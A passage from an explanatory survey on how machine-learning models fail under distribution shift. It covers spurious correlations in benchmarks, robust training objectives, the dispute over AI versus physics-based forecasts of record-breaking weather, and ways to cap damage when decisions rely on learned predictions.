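Despite these failures, models that are more accurate on familiar data have often been more accurate on new data too. Researchers found this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, when they compared many models on standard test sets. It concerns how models rank, so all of them may still do much worse on the new data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested training methods designed for new conditions on seven collections of images and found that carefully implemented ordinary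 training did as well as the best of these methods.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the choice of test sets explains much of the strong positive correlation between models' accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. Suppose a classifier identifies cows by the grass they stand on. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, the shortcut still works and the correlation holds. A test reveals the shortcut only if it changes the link between grass and cows enough to cause errors, and the correlation should then no longer be strong and positive. In most leading test sets it still is, so they are poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

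Models that are more accurate on familiar inputs can also be more accurate on a new test set overall, yet less accurate on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using four collections of images, and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new images was 0.86. The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On one subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on these.

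Such subsets varied widely in size. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Models | Total size | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images from one new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
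| Everyday objects from another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images from a different new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for negative correlations might find chance patterns. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The X-ray result held even when the two groups had different types of architecture, though the strength of the correlation changed. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard cases.

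The subsets still come from a search, and nobody has shown that a hospital would receive such a mix of patients. Their makeup is also hard to describe. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for less common conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% overall, which is too small a difference for a doctor to tell which patients are affected.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make accuracy on shifted inputs negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar inputs. A network may use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features can then cause errors when the inputs shift.

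### How far broad pretraining helps

Many current models are pretrained on very large and varied collections of text or images. Their training data therefore covers more kinds of input and more combinations of features, such as cows on beaches. But Salaudeen, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

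Salaudeen and colleagues tested broadly pretrained models of images and text on their difficult subsets without further training. The negative correlations disappeared, and the remaining correlations ranged from 0.62 for everyday objects to 1.00 for tissue images. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because they had not trained these models on either the familiar or the new images, so the test no longer compared performance inside and outside the training data. Many of the images are public, and pretraining may have included all of them.

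In direct tests, how much accuracy language models lose depends on how the input changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) altered the surface form of the inputs in several tasks. In a task of working out whom a sentence refers to, rewording the sentence templates cut accuracy from 98% to 71%, and changing the language instead cut it to 83%. In a task about prices, typing errors cut accuracy from 96% to 80%, but a different currency format cut it only to 91%. Lengthening the input in a task about the Harry Potter books cut accuracy only from 97% to 96%.

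Those results come from a model that answered only 65% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which leading models now do far better. Later training can also help with rare tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained for reasoning, was much better than its predecessors at unusual variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 was still more accurate when the text or the task was common. Broad training now covers many more kinds of input, but neither the size of the training set nor a high average score shows which inputs are still unusual.

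### Training against a set of distributions

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the training distribution P. Some researchers train a model together with the rule that will later combine it with a fallback. More commonly, they change the objective for the model alone. Distributionally robust optimisation starts with a set 𝒰 of distributions that might occur in use and solves

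minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The inner maximum finds the distribution in 𝒰 on which the current network has the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If 𝒰 only caps how much more frequent an input can become, the objective is the average loss over the worst inputs, the tail measure described earlier. A larger 𝒰 protects against more shifts, but some of them will probably never happen, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that training for them can produce overly pessimistic models.

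Worst-group training divides the examples into known groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and lets 𝒰 contain every mixture of them. If group g has average loss L_g and makes up a share q_g of the mixture, the mixture's average loss is the sum of q_g × L_g. This sum is largest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest L_g, so the objective reduces to that group's average loss. Minimizing it protects against any change in the shares of these groups.

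Worst-group training can raise the average loss. Suppose network A, the predictor from the earlier example, loses 10 on each rare input, while network B loses 0.5 on each rare input and 0.05 on each common one. When 0.1% of inputs are rare, A's average loss is 0.030 and B's is 0.050. Ordinary training produces A, while worst-group training produces B despite its higher average loss. B has the lower average loss once more than about 0.3% of inputs are rare.

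The method can work with little loss of average accuracy, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it fails when a large network can fit every training example perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to reduce, yet the network still makes many errors on new examples from some groups. Penalising large weights more heavily or stopping the training early solved much of this problem. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. If a group has many wrong labels, training may also concentrate on fitting those errors.

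The method also requires someone to identify the groups. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead uses a small number of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to help define the set. This improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on birds with misleading backgrounds and 49.5% on portraits, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. Such inputs are available only after the new conditions have begun, unless someone can collect them in advance.

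Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that have been altered to make it fail. For each example x, a search looks for a small change δ that raises the loss as much as possible. In an image, "small" might mean that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. The network then trains on x + δ with the original label. This protects against small, deliberate changes to inputs, but it can lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Suppose one strong feature gives the right label 90% of the time, and many faint features together raise the accuracy to 99%. If an attacker can reverse the faint features, the safest network ignores them and is right only 90% of the time, even when nobody attacks. The search is also usually imperfect, so a network may still fail on an allowed change that the search missed.

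None of these objectives limits the loss under distributions outside the chosen set. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a test with two groups of coloured digits, in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one group and 80% in the other. Suppose shape gives the right label 75% of the time. A classifier that uses colour is right at least 80% of the time in every mixture of the two groups, so worst-group training selects it over one that uses shape. If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in use, the colour classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape classifier is still right 75% of the time.

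Even if 𝒰 contains every distribution on the training range, training does not limit the error outside that range. Suppose a network fits x² with ten straight segments of equal width between −1 and 1. The objective is then the largest error anywhere in the interval. Its lowest possible value is f″h²/16 = 0.005, where f″ = 2 is the rate at which the curve's slope changes and h = 0.2 is the width of a segment. The last segment of this best fit has a slope of 1.8 and reaches about 4.6 at x = 3, where the error is 4.4, almost 900 times the largest error inside the interval. Training on examples up to x = 3 would correct that error, but the network would still continue in a straight line beyond x = 3.

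## Weather forecasting: better averages and a dispute over record-breaking extremes

Record-breaking weather falls outside the range of past measurements, so it tests how well learned predictors extrapolate. Physics-based models such as HRES calculate changes in the atmosphere from equations that also apply to new extremes, while learned models depend on a few decades of past data. Olivetti (2024) found learned models competitive on temperature and wind extremes in most regions, but tests of this kind often count the top 5% of values as extreme, and the training data contain many such days.

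### Forecasts of records in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record.

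In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many cells for several days, so these are not all separate events. Not every record reflects dangerous weather, since an unusually mild January day also counts as a heat record.

Zhang and colleagues measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models did better on wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018.

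The learned models generally forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which would fit neural networks' general difficulty with extrapolation. The three models also tended to err on the same events, so averaging them may offer little protection.

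### Why a good average forecast understates extremes

Two papers challenged this interpretation in October 2026: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both start from the fact that engineers usually train models that issue a single forecast to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises this error is the conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes given the current conditions.

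Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The best forecast by squared error is the mean, 39 °C, with an average squared error of 5. A forecast of 42 °C would have an average squared error of 14. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, it breaks the record, and the best forecast by this measure is three degrees too low.

The underestimate also grows as the selection becomes stricter. Outcomes above 37 °C average 40 °C, one degree more than the forecast. Those above 39 °C average 41 °C, and the only one above 41 °C is 42 °C, so the gap grows to two degrees and then three. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this in general. If Z is the outcome and μ its conditional mean, then

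E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0

for any threshold u that the outcome may or may not exceed, and raising u can never make the underestimate smaller. Larger errors on larger records are therefore not enough to show that a model has a cap. The proof holds for a fixed set of forecast information, however, and real tests pool many different situations, so the growth need not be steady.

HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it does not average over possible outcomes in this way. That difference can reverse the ranking of two forecasts even when they contain the same information. Suppose temperatures and forecasts both follow bell curves around the seasonal normal, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees and a correlation of 0.8. The conditional mean temperature then departs from normal by 0.8 times as much as the forecast does.

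| | Original forecast | Same forecast, multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE over all days | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 15 degrees above normal | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| RMSE on those days | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The second forecast is better on average and worse on the extreme days, but anyone could recover the first from it by dividing by 0.8. A forecast of 15 degrees above normal every day would have no error at all on the extreme days. Scoring forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

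Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also checked the cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though on a much smaller set of cases. Engineers had fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on ECMWF's own estimates of the weather from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year, so if anything it should have had an advantage.

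They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see how many records it could catch at a given rate of false alarms. If GraphCast's only fault had been overly moderate forecasts, this should have closed much of the gap, but HRES remained better at every lead time. These results make it hard to attribute the whole difference to selection.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used a more flexible correction and got a different result. The correction converted each single forecast for 2020 into a probability distribution, assuming only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. This removes systematic bias and keeps the information in the forecast. GraphCast then did better than HRES, judged against ERA5, on monthly records of temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at every lead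 time tested.

That result measures what the forecasts could achieve, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same outcomes they used for scoring. In real use, the distributions would have to be fitted to earlier years. The method gives probability only to values that have already occurred, so it could never predict a new record. They also summarise a follow-up, written with Zhang, that uses data from 2022. In that study, HRES still did best at short lead times after the correction, but it no longer consistently outperformed the learned models.

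### Scoring probabilities instead of single values

Probability forecasts avoid the problem with the conditional mean if the score counts false alarms as well as missed records. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a record is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If only the days with records counted, the 10% forecast would score 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for the exaggerated forecast of 50%.

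A score is called proper if no forecast can do better, on average, than the true probabilities. To include the size of a record as well as its occurrence, both October papers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, taken over all z above the record u,

where x is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold beyond the record. It remains proper because the record is fixed before the forecast is made.

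Wessel and colleagues applied these scores to ensembles, which are sets of forecasts (called members) whose spread represents the uncertainty. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue raw model output.

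| Heat records, 2022 | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records that occurred for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

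The raw physics-based ensemble often had no member that reached the record. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature exceeded every member of that ensemble in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

However, the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast is not a proper score, because an ensemble can lower it just by spreading its members more widely. The corrected ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure but forecast too many records. Both learned ensembles clearly beat the corrected ensemble on the proper scores, so a wider spread does not fully explain their advantage on heat records.

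### Records broken by larger margins

If learned models' forecasts were capped, their disadvantage should grow as the weather moved further beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this with four learned ensembles on forecasts for 2022. They defined a record's depth as its distance beyond the highest or lowest value since 1979, divided by the local standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes.

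For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew with depth. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better at a depth of 2. For cold, they were still 20–42% better at that depth, but only WeatherNext 2's advantage had grown. The learned ensembles did less well on wind. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 and another learned ensemble, U-Cast, were almost 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. A small version of the learned model GenCast was worse on wind records throughout.

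The heat result calls for caution because only 28 cases reached a depth of 2, and many of them may belong to the same few heatwaves. Most of the improvement also came from cases in which no such record occurred. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat records of this depth about eight times as often as they happened, so an ensemble that forecast them less often scored much better by avoiding false alarms. In the 28 cases where such a record did occur, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

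Scoring only those 28 cases raises the forecaster's dilemma again, since it favours an ensemble that forecasts too many records. But false alarms and missed records can have very different consequences. Opening cooling centres unnecessarily wastes some of a city's money, while failing to open them when they are needed may lead to deaths. The standard scores do not account for this difference, so a better score does not guarantee better decisions.

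For cold records at the same depth, WeatherNext 2 did outperform the physics-based ensemble on the events that occurred. Its threshold-weighted score averaged 0.38 degrees over 203 cases, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble.

### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, which describes current conditions and is the starting point for HRES. The operational analysis uses a newer model than ERA5 and a finer grid, about 9 km instead of 31 km, and the two differ most over mountains. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 in both.

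Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the single-forecast models of 2020 to see how much this matters. They kept the forecasts and the selected records the same and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table shows the RMSE of forecasts made two days ahead, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
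|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat, HRES was the worst of the four when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored HRES against the operational analysis but the learned models against ERA5. In this table, that would mean comparing 0.87 with about 1.4. When they scored all the models against the operational analysis, HRES was still the best, as it is here.

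The reversal on heat also appeared when Van Velthoven and colleagues considered all days, and when they selected cases in which both HRES and a learned model forecast a record. Selecting extreme outcomes therefore does not explain it. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever data they used. But when they selected wind cases by forecast rather than by outcome, the learned models did better against ERA5, so HRES's advantage on wind depends partly on how cases are selected.

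The newer ensembles have the same problem. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which engineers had tuned to the operational analysis, lost most of their advantage on heat records when Wessel and colleagues tested them against ERA5, and at some lead times they did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Weather stations offer a more independent test, although the operational analysis and ERA5 both use station measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, when the forecasts were for a different time of day. The learned ensembles still missed many records, with 50–52% exceeding every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

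### What the replies leave open

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. For heat, the evidence now contradicts that expectation when it is read as a claim about which system forecasts better. But Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on how far learned models can extrapolate. They tested one variable in one year, and rarer events such as tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall may provide too few cases for the same kind of test.

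A local record may also be ordinary elsewhere. A temperature that is new for London in July may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world can learn from both. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. However, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which FourCastNet, another learned model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. Removing whole types of extreme event from the training data tests extrapolation more directly than counting local records.

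For someone who relies on a single forecast, the size of an underestimate may matter more than its cause. If a heat warning is issued only when the forecast exceeds a fixed temperature, forecasting the conditional mean will trigger too few warnings, whether or not the model can extrapolate. Biegert and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows this can allow for the bias, because there may still be a considerable chance of extreme heat when the forecast is just below the threshold.

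### How forecasting centres use both

In KIT's press release about the study, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses. Forecasting centres already run both kinds of system. ECMWF put its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the learned ensemble outperforms the physics-based one on most medium-range measures of accuracy and reliability, and a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

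AIFS ENS starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions, so the two systems are not independent. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade of the physics-based system in 2026, the change caused a distribution shift for AIFS ENS, and its existing version performed worse with the new starting data. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a second version on test data from the upgraded system and introduced it together with the upgrade on 12 May. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two of the models in the dispute. It also removed a third, HRES, as a separate forecast because it duplicated a member of the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2026).

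insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA, the American weather agency, runs a hybrid ensemble of 31 members from a physics-based system and 31 from a learned one. The hybrid consistently outperforms both systems on most major measures. The learned system needs about 9% of the computing resources of the physics-based one, but its developers are still working on the range of outcomes it produces. Combining the systems helps when they make different errors. If every learned member fails to predict a record-breaking extreme, some physics-based members may still predict it.

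If the two ensembles have equal numbers of members, the pooled probability of a record is the average of their probabilities. Its Brier score is never worse than the average of their two scores, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. It can still be worse than the better ensemble's score, because the other ensemble always gets half the weight.

ECMWF is also testing a closer combination. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, let a learned ensemble guide the large-scale weather patterns in a physics-based one. At each time step, they add a correction to the physics-based model's temperature and rotation of the air:

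correction per hour = −(physics-based value − learned value) / 12 hours.

On its own, this would halve the difference about every eight hours. The correction applies only to patterns wider than about 2,000 km in the lower atmosphere and builds up over the first half day. The physics-based model calculates the smaller features, such as the intense core of a tropical cyclone.

In forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, the combination improved on the physics-based ensemble by the equivalent of up to two days' lead time in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. It improved forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks without worsening forecasts of their intensity. Near the ground, Polichtchouk and colleagues typically found an improvement of only 1–3% when they compared the forecasts with station measurements. The strength of the correction does not depend on whether the learned forecast is right,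 so a learned forecast with the wrong large-scale pattern would pull the physics-based model towards the same error.

### Averages and tails

Heat records had little effect on average error in the 2020 data. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, they made up 7,754 of about 4.6 million cases. Against ERA5, GraphCast's RMSE two days ahead was 0.975 degrees over all cases and 1.42 degrees on the heat records. Ignoring the small effect of weighting cells by area, doubling its errors on every heat record would have raised the overall RMSE only to about 0.980 degrees, which someone comparing models by that figure would hardly have noticed.

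Comparing forecasts only on record-breaking events can reveal such a failure, but it can also make a sound forecast look worse than it is. Even a fair comparison on extremes only ranks the available systems, and the best of them may still do poorly. WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble at the weather stations, but for about half of the heat records there, none of its ensemble members reached the observed temperature.

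## How a decision rule magnifies a wrong prediction, and how a fixed trust setting caps the damage

A forecast error does harm only when someone acts on the forecast, and the amount of harm depends on how they act. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for B. Suppose the skier follows a forecast of y days, buying on the first day if y is at least B and otherwise renting throughout. With B = 100, a forecast of 150 days before a one-day season costs the skier 100 instead of 1, which is B times the optimum. A forecast of 50 days before a 10,000-day season costs 10,000 instead of 100, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the season.

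The extra cost in money is easier to limit. Kumar and colleagues prove that the obedient skier never pays more than the optimum plus the forecast error η. If y and the true length T are on the same side of B, the skier pays the optimum. If only y reaches B, the extra cost is B − T, which is at most y − T. If only T reaches B, the extra cost is T − B, which is less than T − y. A forecast that misses by one day near the threshold therefore adds at most 1 to the cost. Purohit calls the obedient skier's rule "blind trust" in *Three Flavors of Predictions in Online Algorithms*.

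Some procedures limit the extra work that even a large error causes. Princeton University's *Algorithms with Predictions* (2025) gives the example of searching for an entry in a sorted list of n items. The search starts at the predicted position, moves away in steps that double in size until it has passed the entry, and then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. This takes about 2 log₂ η comparisons if the prediction is η places off. In a list of 1,000 items, an error of 8 places takes about 6 comparisons and the worst possible error about 20, compared with 10 for a search without a prediction.

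### Choosing the highest prediction

Picking the option with the highest predicted value tends to magnify prediction errors. Suppose a model scores 1,000 designs whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores 999 perfectly but gives the worst design 1.01, the highest score. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, is still about 0.99, yet an engineer who builds the top-scoring design builds the worst one. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that this can happen at any R² below 1.

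The problem can arise without such an unlucky error. Even if a model's errors average zero, the option it scores highest is likely to be one it overrates. Ma and Zhao call the expected overestimate the selection tax and show that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N options, where σ measures the typical size of the errors. If all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the model overrates the top-scoring option by about 2.5σ on average when there are 100 options, and by about 4.9σ when there are a million.

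Selection can also turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a model badly overrates 0.1% of options and always gives them the highest scores. A test on random options would find an error rate of 0.1%. But a random pool of 1,000 options contains at least one overrated option 63% of the time, and a rule that picks the highest score will then choose it.

Choosing the option with the best prediction can itself cause a distribution shift. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts the effect of a treatment from its level. The model is almost perfectly accurate on past data, where the levels were spread evenly, but it greatly overestimates the benefit at the level that looks best. Once everyone receives that level, the model's accuracy at other levels no longer matters. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents search for better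 wing designs, has a similar problem. Its fast approximate model is least reliable far from its training data, which is where the search leads.

Ma and Zhao recommend testing the whole selection procedure by repeatedly drawing a pool of options, letting the model choose one, and checking only that choice against reality. They compared 432 fitted models on three design tasks. With 120 such rounds, the test results had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the models' choices turned out in use, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33. But the test is valid only for the options it draws from, and it has to be repeated after retraining or a shift.

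### Why a fixed mixture has no limit

An obvious way to protect the skier is to follow the forecast only some of the time. Suppose the skier tosses a weighted coin before the season, obeys the forecast with probability 1 − λ and uses the break-even rule with probability λ. Here λ is the trust parameter, a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, and a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. Since costs are never negative,

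expected cost ≥ (1 − λ) × cost of obeying the forecast.

Zhao and colleagues point out that if the cost of following the forecast has no limit, neither does the expected cost. Even a 1% chance of following it is too high. If the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts a million, the expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 199, or about 10,200, which is 102 times the optimum.

When the decision is a quantity, such as how much water to pump, taking a weighted average of the predicted action and the fallback's action does not cap the loss. If the predictor has weight w, moving its action by a distance d moves the average by w × d. If the loss grows without limit as the action gets worse, a bad enough prediction can therefore cause an arbitrarily large loss.

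Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, prove this for a controller whose risk must stay within 1 + μ times the fallback's, where μ is a cost allowance. No fixed weight above zero can guarantee that for any finite μ if the predictor can be arbitrarily bad. Their proof assumes that the fallback's risk is at most κ times the optimal risk R*, and that risk rises at least as fast as a parabola as the action moves away from the best one, u*. If the guarantee holds, the averaged action has a risk of at most (1 + μ)κR* and must therefore lie within some fixed distance of u*. The fallback's action also lies within a fixed distance of u*. But

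averaged action − u* = w × (predicted action − u*) + (1 − w) × (fallback's action − u*),

so the predicted action can't be arbitrarily far from u* either. The guarantee therefore fails for predictions beyond some distance. With κ = 2, μ = 0.5 and a risk that grows as the square of the distance, that distance is at most about 3.8√R* for a weight of one half, and about 23√R* for a weight of one tenth. A smaller weight tolerates a larger error but still not every error.

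Yang and colleagues also simulated pumps that fill the rooftop water tanks of tall buildings. A small neural network was meant to run the pumps when electricity was cheap and clean, while the fallback kept the tanks near half full using an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand. To create a shift, they added random noise to the water demand, with a standard deviation of 30% of maximum demand. The table gives each controller's highest risk in the tests, relative to a reference policy, and its average carbon emissions.

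| | Highest risk, ordinary demand | Highest risk, noisy demand | Carbon, ordinary demand (kg) | Carbon, noisy demand (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 1.14 | 1.24 | 18,278 | 20,577 |
| 20% weight on the network | 2.44 | 3.32 | 17,668 | 20,090 |
| 50% weight on the network | 4.56 | 5.79 | 17,178 | 19,485 |
| Network alone | 6.17 | 11.00 | 16,123 | 18,476 |

The mixtures softened the effect of the noise. But with ordinary demand, a 20% weight already doubled the highest risk while achieving little more than a quarter of the network's carbon savings. All these risks are finite because the noise was finite, so the table can't show what an even worse prediction would do.

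### Where a fixed share does work

A fixed share can give a guarantee if a bad prediction cannot undo the fallback's work. Kumar and colleagues study a computer that must run several jobs of unknown length while keeping the sum of their finishing times low. The fallback divides the machine's time equally among the unfinished jobs and has a competitive ratio of 2. Running the job with the shortest predicted length first is optimal if the predictions are perfect, but its ratio has no fixed limit otherwise. If each method gets half the machine's speed, the fallback's half keeps working on every unfinished job whatever the predictions are. Each job then takes at most twice as long to finish as it would under the fallback alone, so the combined ratio is at most 4. With perfect predictions, it is at most 1.5.

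A coin toss can also work if the algorithm repeats it at every step and each mistake does little damage. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) applies this to caching, matching and a simple class of problems with switching costs. In caching, a known random algorithm marks items as programs request them and removes a random unmarked item when it needs space. The combined rule follows the advice with a fixed probability, but the advice must name an unmarked item. With room for 100 items and a probability of one half, the consistency is 4 and the robustness about 21, compared with a guarantee of about 10 for the algorithm alone. Bad advice can cause an extra miss, but the next decision gets a new toss, which limits the loss. The loss of a skier who rents on bad advice has no such limit, and Dallot and colleagues consider their approach best suited to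 long sequences of decisions.

### Clipping the prediction

A different way to limit the damage is to restrict how far the prediction can move the decision. Clipping uses the predicted action if it lies within a distance c of the fallback's action and otherwise uses the nearest point of that band. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action, then

loss of the clipped action ≤ loss of the fallback + L × c,

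because the two actions are never more than c apart. The size of the prediction error doesn't appear in this limit.

Suppose a shop's fallback is to order 100 units, demand turns out to be 100, and each surplus unit costs 1. If a faulty prediction is 1,000 and the shop averages it with the fallback, giving the prediction 10% weight, it orders 190 units and loses 90. If the shop instead clips the prediction to within c = 5 units of the fallback, it orders 105 and loses 5. But clipping limits the benefit of a good prediction just as strictly. If demand really is 1,000 units, the clipped order covers only 5 of the 900 units that the fallback would miss.

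The best width therefore depends on how much the fallback leaves to correct. In *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*, Yang and Das (2026) simulate a magnetic microrobot pushing a cell along a curve while the surrounding fluid flows back and forth. A standard controller sets the robot's velocity, and a learned model adds a correction, limited in each direction to a fixed fraction of top speed. They tried fractions of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and 0.15 worked best. They also switch the correction off while the robot approaches the cell, because the standard controller is reliable there and the learned model can steer the robot into a bad position.

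This is a practical safeguard without a proven limit on the loss. A small change in velocity can make the robot lose contact with the cell, so no moderate value of L describes the effect. The limit L × c also covers only one decision. If an action changes the situation for later decisions, small deviations can add up.

### Moving the purchase day

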